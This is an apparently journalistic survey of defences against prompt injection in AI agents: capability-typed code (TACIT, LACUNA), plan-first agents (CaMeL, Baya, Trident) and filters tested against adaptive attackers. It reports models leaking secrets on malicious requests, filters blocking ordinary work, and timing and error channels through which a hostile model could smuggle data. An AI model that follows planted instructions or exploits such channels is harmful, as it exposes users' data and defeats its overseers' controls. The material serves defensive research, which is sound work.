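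The manager still has to see the answer, so TACIT has two outputs, one that goes to the hosted model and one that appears only on the user's screen. Both show the same text for ordinary values. If a program prints a classified summary, the manager can read it, but the hosted model receives only `Classified(****)`.

This also makes follow-up questions safer, because an earlier result stays in its wrapper and the model can write new code that uses the result without seeing its contents.

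This protection makes failures harder for the model to detect. An error message might quote the data, so TACIT hides errors that occur inside `map`. Odersky and colleagues warn the models in their instructions that such a failure looks like success from the outside, while the user sees nothing. If a date in the order table had an unexpected format, the wholesaler's manager could get a blank screen, and the generator would receive no sign that anything needed fixing.

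### Fitting the sales assistant into TACIT

The page from lampepfl, Odersky's research group, shows how to add a database to TACIT. A program asks for a database capability and can then call `query`, a function that takes SQL.

The Scala compiler treats the SQL as plain text and doesn't check it. A command to delete the order table has the same type as a harmless query about sales, so the wholesaler would still need the read-only login.

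The `query` function in the example also returns its rows without a wrapper. The company would have to change it to return classified rows and write a function that charts them on the manager's screen. Sending a list to the printing firm would require another function that accepts a classified list and looks up the firm's address itself. Generated programs could then choose which customers to put on the list but not where it goes. A hostile program could still send the printer a list of all 4,000 customers instead of the 300 in the north.

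The company has to write and review such functions carefully, because they are allowed to do things that generated code is not. Odersky and colleagues report that the reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines long, and that the tools for one kind of work take a few hundred more.

### What 131 trials showed

To test whether TACIT prevents leaks, Odersky and colleagues gave AI agents a programming project with a folder of secrets, including access keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 planted instructions, for 120 trials. Another 11 trials had no planted text. Instead, the user asked for the secrets, openly in 5 trials and with a false justification in 6, such as being an administrator dealing with an emergency.

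Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 each went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in wrappers and once without. The researchers counted a leak whenever secret text appeared in the agent's output.

| | Wrappers on, either model | Wrappers off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wrappers off, MiniMax M2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaks in 120 trials with planted instructions | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Leaks in 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 | 8 |
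| Share of all 131 trials without a leak | 100% | 98.5% | 91.6% |

Ten of the 13 leaks came from the 11 malicious requests. Planted instructions caused only 3 leaks in 240 trials even without the wrappers, so this test provides little evidence of how much TACIT helps against prompt injection. It provides better evidence of how much TACIT helps when a model complies with malicious requests. MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 malicious trials without the wrappers and in none with them.

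The wrappers hide classified values from the hosted model and its supplier, but not from the user. If the user asks a program to print one, TACIT shows it on the user's screen.

The wrappers didn't stop the agents from doing ordinary tasks. Claude completed 99.2% of them with the wrappers and 83.3% without, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with the wrappers and 88.3% without. Claude scored lower without them because it sometimes ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about a planted instruction, and Odersky and colleagues don't claim that the wrappers made it better.

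### Whether models can write such code

Models have seen far less Scala than Python, and hardly any that uses capture checking, so Odersky and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar language makes the models less capable. On τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer service test, they compared agents that wrote Scala programs with agents that made ordinary tool calls. The Scala agents scored slightly higher with all three models, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, completed 75.5% of the shop tasks with Scala and 74.6% with tool calls.

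Odersky and colleagues also gave MiniMax M2.5 the 300 real software faults in SWE-bench Lite. It fixed 41.7% of them through TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools, a difference of five faults. They suspect that general programming depends more on running operating system commands, which is awkward to do through TACIT.

The compiler caused little delay. It typically checks a program in less than a second, and between 0.3% and 8% of the programs in τ²-bench needed another attempt, depending on the model and the kind of work.

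These results show that models can write the language, but they mostly don't measure how much harder tasks become when data is hidden from the models. The tools in τ²-bench returned customers' details and bookings as ordinary values, so the models could read everything they needed.

### Checking each step in its place

Several of the same EPFL researchers take the idea further in *LACUNA*, which objects to sandboxes because they may stop a script halfway. A programmer leaves a gap in a program and describes the task and the type of result needed. When the program reaches the gap, a model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code as if the programmer had typed it there.

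The compiler accepts or rejects the code as a whole. In one example, a program holds a balance of 100 and asks the model to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model writes:

```
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The second line produces text instead of a number, so the compiler rejects both lines and the balance stays at 100. Under STELP's approach, the first line could have changed the balance before the second line failed. TACIT also checks a whole program before running any of it. But if a program passes the check and then fails for another reason, such as a lost connection, neither system can undo the part that has already run.

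*LACUNA* also allows permissions to change from step to step, because the code in each gap can use only what is available at that point in the program. The wholesaler could give the model access to the orders in one gap and to the email function in another. These limits depend on capture checking, which is optional. Without it, the compiler still catches missing names and wrong types, but it doesn't control where data goes.

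LACUNA is also more flexible with classified data. In TACIT, the hosted model has to write the function inside `map` before anyone knows what the data looks like. LACUNA lets the local model write new code there with the data in view, and the compiler makes sure this code is pure too.

The flexibility seems to make the work harder. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 76.0% of 392 τ²-bench tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. The paper describes this as "on par", which is generous, especially since the completion rate for shop tasks fell from 80.9% to 58.8% with LACUNA. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the programs that the model wrote for those tasks, and a rejected program can neither do harm nor help the customer. A weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had 89% of its programs rejected in telephone support.

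### Three systems on the same attacks

Both groups of researchers also adapted AgentDojo for their systems. They used the same two models as CaMeL's developers, whose figures they quote. The percentages in the table are shares of user tasks completed, and the last column counts successful attacks out of roughly 950.

| Model and system | Banking | Office work | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
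| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| o4-mini-high, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high, TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high, LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

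TACIT's single failure barely counts as one, because the agent still booked the hotel the user wanted. The attacker had planted praise for another hotel in the reviews. The agent quoted those reviews in its answer, and AgentDojo counted the mention of the other hotel's name as a success for the attacker.

Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's completion rates comparable to CaMeL's. That is a fair description of the Gemini results, except in travel tasks, where CaMeL completed almost nothing. TACIT was 29 percentage points behind in office tasks and 21 behind in Slack tasks when both used o4-mini-high.

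The test also leaves unclear how much of TACIT's protection came from the compiler. The functions for sending money and email had no capabilities in their types, and according to the models' instructions, actions placed inside `map` would take effect at once. A program could apparently act on classified data, so the compiler wouldn't have stopped a payment to an attacker. But emails, files and reviews arrived in wrappers, so the model that wrote the code never read the planted text. This protection, which the wholesaler also gets by sending only the schema, would not help against a model that was hostile from the start.

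LACUNA's few failures have a different cause. Its developers point out that an attacker can still steer a model into misusing a permission that the task requires. If the user asks an agent to send a message, the agent's code must be able to send messages, and the compiler will also accept code that sends the wrong one.

### What the compiler doesn't check

Odersky and colleagues treat correctness as a separate problem, so a program that passes every check can still give the manager a misleading chart. A program can also do damage within its permissions, since TACIT's capability for a folder lets it delete the files inside.

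Secrets can leak through timing. A function inside `map` can't send anything, but it can run longer if a customer's balance is above some amount, which reveals that fact to anyone who can measure the delay. Each leak gives away very little, but a hostile model could write many programs.

If TACIT allows a program to start outside commands, the compiler cannot control what those commands do. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only a few specific commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. The sales assistant does not need outside commands, so the wholesaler could forbid them.

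The largest assumption is that the compiler and TACIT's functions contain no serious mistakes. Researchers have proved the basic theory of capture checking sound and checked the proofs by computer. They have not yet proved that safe mode provides everything TACIT needs, and even if they do, the software could differ from the theory. According to Scala's documentation, capture checking is "still highly experimental and unstable".

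The compiler doesn't provide all of the protection. *Safe Scala an introduction*, from VirtusLab, a software company that works with EPFL, explains that trusted functions have to make certain checks while the program runs, such as whether a web address is on the approved list. Programmers mark these functions as safe, and the compiler accepts the mark without verifying it. Generated code can't use the mark, but any program that calls a marked function could exploit a mistake in it.

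TACIT is still a research system. EPFL and VirtusLab are building CapybaraClaw, an agent for everyday use, on top of it, according to the Scala Days talk description *Making the AI agents safe with Scala*. A company that adopted TACIT now would be wise to run it inside a sandbox, so that an attacker who found a mistake in the compiler would still have to break out of the sandbox.

VirtusLab also warns against classifying too much, since agents are useful largely because they can read things. For example, the hosted model can't decide what to do about a customer's complaint if the complaint stays in its wrapper. If the company takes it out, the customer's text reaches the generator again, and the compiler can only limit what the resulting program does.

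## Do filters hold against attackers who adapt?

Once customers' text reaches the generator, the wholesaler depends on its filters and on the supplier's training to keep planted instructions from shaping the code. Supporters of both methods point to falling attack success rates. Critics reply that most of those rates come from fixed attacks, which are written once and never changed, whereas a real attacker who fails can try again. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises in response to how the defence reacts. DataFilter stopped nearly all fixed attacks but only 17% of adaptive ones.

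### Training against an automated attacker

Suppliers now train their models against adaptive attacks too. OpenAI built GPT-Red, a model that sends another model a text, observes the response and tries again. It trained GPT-Red alongside varied defending models, so both sides kept improving, and then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on a benchmark of direct prompt injection as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model from four months earlier.

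OpenAI's paper *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that robustness improves when the attacker searches longer, training increases, and the practice scenarios are more varied. OpenAI expects each attacker to make the next model more robust. This extends the approach in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which used automated attacks on the company's browser agent to find and fix weaknesses before criminals could use them.

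A ratio of one to six doesn't show how many attacks still succeed. GPT-Red has also had less practice with attacks that span several messages or involve more than text, and OpenAI still calls robustness to such attacks "a hard, open problem".

### Twelve defences, 800 attempts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the critics' best-known evidence. Its team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

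The filter tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. An automated attacker had up to 800 attempts at each scenario and revised its text based on the results. The table shows the results for filters protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median leaves out scenarios where the attacker never succeeded.

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
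| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard did best, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks completed by almost half. The other filters mostly delayed the attacker by a few attempts. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. Even without a filter, the fixed attack never worked on it, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. PIGuard lowered that to 49%.

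Training did no better in this test. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to ignore planted instructions. The training reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the adaptive attack still succeeded 96% of the time. The attacker did need more attempts, a median of 37 instead of 14.

Nasr and colleagues attribute Meta SecAlign's failure to training on attacks prepared in advance. They note that image recognition models became meaningfully robust only when the attacks kept changing during training, and then only against the kinds of attack used. GPT-Red also keeps changing its attacks during training, so Meta SecAlign's failure is weak evidence about GPT-5.6.

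### What the attacker can see

Unlike the wholesaler's customers, the automated attacker saw the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. If the filter blocks a text with a score of 0.99 and a revision with a score of 0.80, the attacker knows the revision was an improvement, which it couldn't tell from the verdicts alone.

An attacker with less information can still succeed. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested one that could only count how often its text had worked. It didn't know which defence it faced and had six rounds of revision. Here is how PIGuard did in both studies:

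| Study | Protected model | What the attacker saw of the filter | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Verdict and score | 0% | 71% |
| Nasr and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini | Verdict and score | 0% | 49% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Nothing | 0% | 28% |
| Ma and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Nothing | 0% | 4.6% |

The score probably explains part of the difference, but the models, the scenarios and the number of attempts differed too. Neither study ran the same attack with and without the score.

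Nasr and colleagues made a similar comparison with MELON, a defence that works partly because attackers don't know how it checks the model. Their attacker succeeded in 76% of scenarios without knowing how the check worked, and in 95% when it knew. They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and over 500 entrants, who weren't told about the defences. For every challenge, at least one entrant found a text that worked. However, the entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, so they could learn from each failure.

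A customer typing in the wholesaler's comments box sees neither the filter's score nor the chart. They might learn that an attack had worked if stolen data reached them, but they would learn almost nothing from a failure. Each new attempt would also take another order, and somebody might notice dozens of small orders with strange comments. These obstacles make a search like the one in the first table slow and risky. They protect the company less if it uses a filter that anyone can download, since an attacker who guesses which one can practise on a private copy.

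### When the request leaves the decision to the data

How well a filter holds also depends on how fully the user specifies the task. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks on this basis. Some requests name the action and all its details. Others leave out a detail, such as the amount of a bill, that the agent must read from a file. The vaguest tell the agent to do whatever it finds on a to-do list.

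With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17% of the fully specified tasks and 54% of the vaguest. If the user has told the agent to follow a document, instructions in the document are expected, so a filter that looks for instructions has little basis for flagging a malicious one.

Attacks succeeded much less often against the policy gate Progent, at most 11% of the time even in the vaguest tasks, because its rules usually allowed the agent only to read data. The manager's question about the largest northern customers is fully specified, which lowers the wholesaler's risk. A request to "deal with whatever customers have asked for in their notes" would be far riskier.

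### Detectors that protect by blocking too much

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, used the same adaptive attacker to compare defences on several open-weight models. The results for detectors were uneven:

- Prompt Guard 2 let the models complete all their ordinary tasks, but adaptive attacks succeeded almost as often as with no defence.
- PIGuard and a detector based on a small model called DeBERTa stopped nearly all attacks in the Slack and travel tasks. On the more capable models, they also lost between 37% and 53% of the ordinary tasks.

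PIGuard's resistance is therefore real, but few companies would accept an assistant that fails at nearly half its work. A fair comparison would set every filter to the same false alarm rate.

Russinovich's own defence, CounterSteer, changes a model's internal signals while the model reads outside text, so that it is less likely to follow instructions in that text. CounterSteer reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 67% to 17.5%, and the model still completed over 90% as many ordinary tasks as before. The wholesaler can't use CounterSteer because it requires access to the model's internals.

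Training did well in one of these tests. The attacker tried to change a value in an otherwise legitimate action, such as the recipient of a payment, and had 24 attempts at each of 18 cases. The attacker succeeded in only one case against a version of gpt-oss-20b trained with SecAlign, the method behind Meta SecAlign, and in at least 13 against each of the other defences. But SecAlign's training had included the kinds of wording that the attacker used, which may explain why it did so much better here than against Nasr and colleagues.

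### Google DeepMind's swarm of attackers

The newest test, from Google DeepMind, includes models from late 2026. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI agents up to 320 attempts in total at each of 100 synthetic scenarios. The agents could share notes and see one another's best results.

In each scenario, the attackers tried to make a model perform a harmless action unrelated to its task. In one example, the user wanted to book a tutoring session and the attackers wanted the model to record a blood pressure reading. Using harmless actions removed a second defence, because a model that would otherwise obey the planted text might refuse a harmful action when it recognises the harm. The researchers also switched off Gemini's outside defences, such as filters.

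When Gemini 4 Argon, the most capable attacker in the study, ran the attacks, the models resisted in these shares of scenarios:

| Model under attack | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted all 320 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
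| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

This table offers some support to both sides, since Gemini 4 Argon did far better than the Flash models, but attacks on it still succeeded in a third of the scenarios. The attacker mattered as much as the defender. When one of the three Flash models ran the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario, so a test with last year's attacker would have given it a perfect score.

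The same paper reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models score under 1% on attacks carried over from the Gray Swan Arena, a public contest in which people try to mislead AI agents. That sounds like a contradiction, but the contestants wrote those attacks for other models and nobody revised them for the new ones. The number of attempts matters too. Suppose that each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of working. The chance that at least one of 320 attempts works is then:

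1 − 0.999³²⁰ ≈ 27%

This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and some scenarios are easier than others. But it shows that an attacker who keeps trying can succeed in a large share of scenarios even if the model resists well over 99% of single attempts.

The figures in the table probably overstate the danger to a company that keeps its outside defences on and whose attackers want something harmful. In one small test closer to those conditions, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside defences on and succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. The same model had resisted almost no attacks in the main test. But the attacker in the small test was weaker and had far fewer attempts, so the defences alone don't explain the lower success rate.

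### Why a known secret is easier to guard

In one test, one kind of filter stopped every attempt by an adaptive attacker. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's standing instructions. An automated attacker then tried to extract them by chatting with the bot, sending ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds.

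Defences that screened incoming messages or told the model to keep the secrets all failed. The attacker got almost everything out of the bot after 39 rounds against a filter on incoming messages, and after 277 rounds against the most durable instructions. None of these defences had failed completely in a first test of 25 rounds, so a short test would have been misleading.

The exception was an output filter, a simple program that blocked any answer containing text from the standing instructions. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (It describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000.)

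This result is weaker than it looks because the filter and the scoring both searched for exact matches. If the bot had reworded or encoded a secret, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. When the researchers combined all the defences that had failed, without the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and the scores were too low for any of those leaks to include a whole secret.

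The principle behind the output filter is still sound. The company knows the login token in advance, so a program can check whether an answer contains it, whatever the attacker said to the model. A filter that judges intent has to infer what the user meant from text that an attacker can influence.

Generated code can change how a secret is written before sending it, so searching the output for the secret isn't enough. Rules about actions don't have this weakness. For example, a rule can limit email to one printing firm's address, and rewording the message doesn't change where it is sent.

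### Can a model keep instructions and data apart?

If better training could solve the problem completely, companies would only have to wait. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it can't. Their argument has three premises:

1. A model turns the company's instructions and a stranger's text into the same kind of internal numbers, with no label of origin that an outsider can't forge. It can only infer where a piece of text came from.
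2. The stranger's text enters the calculations that decide what the model does. If it didn't, the model couldn't use the text at all.
3. The same content can be written in endless ways, and training covers only a finite number of them.

The first premise leads to a formula. Suppose that half the pieces of text come from the company and half from strangers. The lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is:

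error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the internal patterns of the two kinds of text differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible method would be wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues conclude that no method working entirely inside such a model can guarantee that the model's actions depend only on what a text means and never on how it is written.

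The proof shows less than its conclusion suggests. Training on a finite set of examples can't guarantee correct behaviour on every other input, but the proof's last step concludes from this that the model will get one wrong, which doesn't follow. The overlap between internal patterns is also partly an assumption, which the researchers support with measurements from one small model.

The property they study isn't quite resistance to prompt injection either, since a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however it was written, would fully satisfy their definition. In their experiment, two small models refused all five attacks, but the attacks changed the length and tone of the replies. This shows that outside text can influence a model, but doesn't show that it can take control.

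The theorem is still a good reason not to treat training as a guarantee. It doesn't establish how often attacks will succeed, and a rate of one in a billion would be compatible with it. It also doesn't cover systems in which something outside the model decides which actions to allow, such as a policy gate or a read-only database login. Only some of its premises apply to a separate detector that reads nothing but customer notes. The first doesn't, because everything the detector reads is already known to come from strangers, but the third does, because the detector has learned from a finite set of examples.

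### An experiment that could settle it

No published study tests current models, with all their outside defences on, against the strongest available attacker pursuing harmful goals. The studies described here attacked chatbots and tool-calling agents, and none ran a program like the sales assistant's. A decisive test would attack a system that executes generated code and count an attack as successful only if the code did something harmful.

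The researchers would first set each filter to a false alarm rate that companies could accept, say one in 1,000 harmless records. They would then run the same attacker under three conditions, showing it nothing, only its successes, or the filter's score. For each condition, they would report the success rate after one attempt, ten, a hundred and several thousand. They would repeat the test whenever a more capable attacker appeared, and invite people to compete as well.

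If the attackers' success rate stayed near zero as they improved and made more attempts, the defenders would have a strong case for relying on filters and training. If it kept climbing even when attackers saw only their successes, the critics would be right that these defences mainly delay attackers. If it were low for attackers who see nothing but high for those who see the score, the answer would depend on how much the system reveals to attackers. The wholesaler, whose customers never see the chart, could then rely on a filter that would be unsafe in a public chatbot.

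## How much work can be planned before the data is seen?

In code-then-execute, the generator model writes the whole program before any untrusted data arrives. It never reads the customer's text, so a customer can't refine an attack on it. This only works for jobs that a programmer could write out in full beforehand, and researchers disagree about how many jobs those are.

Supporters of planning in advance think it works for most jobs. Most AI agents that use websites let a model read the latest page and then choose the next step. In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue that this should be the exception, reserved for tasks that need it.

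Critics reply that a useful assistant has to react to what it finds. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper mostly from NVIDIA, gives an example close to the sales assistant. A user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot the trend. The service has retired the address that the program calls, so the call returns an error. An agent that can react looks up the new address and carries on, while a fixed program fails the same way every time.

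A programmer could write a branch for that error in advance. Xiang and colleagues accept that this works for a few predictable failures, but say it doesn't work for tasks like debugging, where each failed test determines what to look at next. They add that an attacker may be able to influence which branch the program takes, the branch steering Foerster and colleagues described.

### Three kinds of task

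Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, a November paper from Berkeley, built a web agent called Baya that plans everything first. They divide tasks into three classes:

| Class | What the task needs | Example on the web | Example at the wholesaler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | An ordinary program | Put the highest-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 in the basket | Chart the twenty largest northern customers |
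| Safe with influence | A fixed program that calls a model to interpret text | Summarise a product's reviews | List the northern customers who have complained about late deliveries |
| Replan-needed | Actions that depend on instructions in the data | Read incoming emails and complete every action item | Do whatever customers have asked for in their notes |

In a "safe" task, no model reads the data while the program runs. In a "safe with influence" task, planted text can distort the model's answer, which can change a value or the choice of a branch, but the text can't add an operation. In a "replan-needed" task, which Baya doesn't support, the text determines what happens next.

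Piet and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Baya, had already sorted the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. They classed 81% of 860 tasks as safe, 19% as safe with influence and none as replan-needed.

Six people assigned these labels by hand, without running an agent. For each task, they asked whether someone could write the program in advance, given a complete and trustworthy list of the site's operations. Real sites rarely offer such a list. The forum's own programming interface supports only 33% of the 129 forum tasks, although Piet and colleagues judged that a program could do all of them if the interface were complete.

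### Benchmarks built for each side

The finding that no task needs replanning depends on which tasks WebArena contains. WebArena marks answers automatically, which favours requests that state exactly what the user wants. People also make requests like "sort out whatever Jane's email asks for", where the steps depend on what the email says.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 such requests in shopping, software and daily life, each of which forces the agent to change its plan along the way. CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that fixes its plan first, completed none of them with any of four models, though no attack on it succeeded. Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing this kind of planning, so a defence can score well there just by sticking to its first plan. *Trident* (2026), which describes another defence, cites a count of 20 AgentDojo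 tasks that depend on the data, which suggests that the count varies greatly with the definition used.

*Trident* also introduces a benchmark, ReplanInject, in which part of the plan depends on the content the agent reads in 43 of 45 tasks. In the paper's main example, a manager called Jane has forwarded a caterer's email with an invoice and a few requests. The user tells the agent to handle the requests, pay from the team account and let Jane know. Nobody can list those requests before reading the email. CaMeL completed its task in only 116 of 1,215 runs on ReplanInject.

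This is weaker evidence against planning ahead than it looks. In 22 of the 43 tasks, the request names the action, and the content only settles a condition or a choice, such as whether a venue is confirmed. A program with a branch could handle that, so these tasks seem to belong in Chow and colleagues' "safe with influence" class. Of CaMeL's 1,099 failed runs, 951 don't show that the plan was impossible to write. In 574 of them, CaMeL's rules about values blocked a harmless call because it depended on untrusted data, and in the other 377, its quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

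None of these benchmarks measures how often people ask for each kind of task at work. Because of how their designers chose the tasks, WebArena has no replan-needed tasks and AgentDyn has only those. A company would learn more from its own records. The wholesaler could sort a month of its managers' questions into the three classes in an afternoon, and most questions about sales figures would probably be safe. The wholesaler also avoids the main obstacle that Piet and colleagues found, because SQL already gives the generator a complete, well-documented way to query the data.

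### How Baya works

Baya handles a task in four steps, the first of which takes place before any user arrives:

1. Developers build a list of trusted operations for each website by hand. Each entry gives the types of the inputs and outputs, what has to be true before the call, what the call changes and which errors it can return. If the site's programming interface lacks a function, such as voting on the forum, the developers write a script that operates the web page instead.
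2. A coding agent receives the user's request and the list, and writes a Python program. It works in a sandbox without network access and never sees the live site. It also writes tests that imitate the site's replies, including errors and empty results.
3. A separate process, which holds the login details, runs the program on the live site. If the program has to interpret text, it can call a quarantined model. Just 11 of 627 programs did so.
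4. If the program fails, the coding agent receives a restricted error message and rewrites the program. It can do this up to three times.

The last step is needed because website documentation is often wrong. In an example from Chow and colleagues, a shop's documentation marks the quantity as optional when adding an item to a wishlist, but the live site rejects the request without it. The error message can reveal this mistake, which the coding agent's tests can't catch because they only imitate what the documentation describes.

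Baya therefore does react, but only to failures and only through a narrow channel. It could recover from the retired billing address in Xiang and colleagues' example if the list of operations included the new address, but it could not read the new documentation.

### What an error message can carry

Python's error messages can quote a customer's text, just as a database's can, so Baya can't simply forward them to the coding agent.

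Chow and colleagues allow only messages that the trusted operations produce. A message may indicate that the quantity is missing, but it may not repeat a review, a username or anything else from the site. The program may report the number of results it found, but not their contents. This protection works only if the developers write every operation correctly. An operation that repeats a stranger's text in an error would reopen the channel, a case that Chow and colleagues exclude from their threat model. The wholesaler avoids this risk if its server sends only error codes from a fixed list.

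Even an error code carries some information, because an attacker may be able to cause one error instead of another. *Trident* measures this information in bits. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among *k* options as log₂ *k* bits. If the model that makes the plan receives at most *b* bits that an attacker could have influenced, the attacker can bring about at most 2ᵇ different courses of action, with everything else held constant.

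For example, suppose the generator receives three error codes, each from a list of 16:

3 × log₂ 16 = 12 bits, and 2¹² = 4,096

The attacker can then choose among at most 4,096 sequences of error codes, and can't add any text. Such limits are often loose. Typical runs on ReplanInject used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback. Even 24 bits in total would allow almost 17 million possibilities, and a single bit can do harm if it selects a harmful action that the rules permit. Trident's developers acknowledge that the limits on bits played no part in their main results, which came from hiding the text, enforcing rules and asking the user.

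Sending back the results themselves is much riskier. In Progent, a policy gate, a model reads the results as they arrive and updates the gate's rules. When the researchers approved every update, attacks on ReplanInject succeeded in 7.0% to 41.8% of runs, depending on the model.

The same danger arises if a step-by-step agent takes over whenever a fixed program fails, because an attacker could then try to make the program fail. Piet and colleagues suggest that the system instead stop and report the error, write a new program from an error code and the user's clarification, or ask the user's permission to continue step by step, with either read-only access or approval for every change.

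Trident takes a middle course for tasks like the caterer's email. The model that makes the plan never reads the email, but it can ask another model limited questions about it and revise the plan after each answer. Tested with four models, Trident completed 54% to 74% of ReplanInject runs under attack. No attack succeeded when the user refused every request that showed the attacker's action, but 3% to 5% succeeded when the user approved everything. On the tasks that critics care about most, where the right actions depend on the content, Trident completed only 22% to 41% of runs under attack.

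### Baya's results

Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two agents that choose one step at a time. One could use the browser and Baya's list of operations, and the other could use only the browser. The attacks came from WASP, a benchmark that plants instructions in web content.

| | Baya | Step by step, with the list | Step by step, browser only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of 581 WebArena tasks completed | 77.8% | 66.7% | 55.1% |
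| WASP attacks that influenced the agent's actions | 0% | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| Average time per task | 327 seconds | 87 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Average model cost per task | $0.70 | $0.34 | $0.16 |

The first row is evidence that planning ahead doesn't have to make an agent less useful. It also fits the TACIT tests, in which agents that wrote programs did about as well as agents that made separate tool calls. The list of operations doesn't explain Baya's lead over the agent that had the same list. Extra computation might explain part of it, since Baya used about twice as many tokens as that agent, which had to stop after 30 steps.

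Baya's lead also depends on the model. Baya completed 22.9 percentage points more tasks than the better of the two step-by-step agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 2.4 points more with GPT-5.6 Luna. On the shop's administration site, the step-by-step agent with the list beat Baya with both GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Some jobs are easier in a browser. A customer can repeat an order with one click, whereas a program has to find the customer's orders, identify the item, fill a new basket, supply the addresses and submit the order.

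Chow and colleagues left out 31 tasks that involved several sites and 42 whose requests were too vague or couldn't be completed reliably. Removing them makes the scoring fairer, but a step-by-step agent has an advantage on vague or careless requests because it can react to what it finds. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who types "furnture". A fixed program may search for the misspelt word, find nothing and stop, while a step-by-step agent would notice the empty result and correct the spelling.

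The attack rates of 16.2% and 25.5% count attacks that made an agent take some action towards the attacker's goal. Almost none reached that goal. The only successes were against the agent with the list when it used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the forum, where 5.6% of attacks worked. Baya's rate of zero follows largely from its design, because the model that chooses the operations never reads the planted text. The test mainly confirms that Chow and colleagues built this separation properly. They didn't test attacks that only distort a value, such as text that tricks an agent into buying a counterfeit.

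A manager would notice a wait of five and a half minutes for a chart. The sales assistant should take much less time, because it only has to write one query, not search through operations like the more than a thousand on the code-hosting site. A company can also reuse a saved program, as FACTS does with its queries.

The table leaves out the work of building the list. Chow and colleagues studied each site's inner workings and documentation by hand, and someone has to update the list whenever a site changes. Having an AI agent explore the site and write the list would save work, but a planted review could lead the agent to write a harmful operation, such as one that fetches reviews and also sends data to a stranger. Every later program that used the operation would then be compromised, even if the model that wrote the program had never read any untrusted text.

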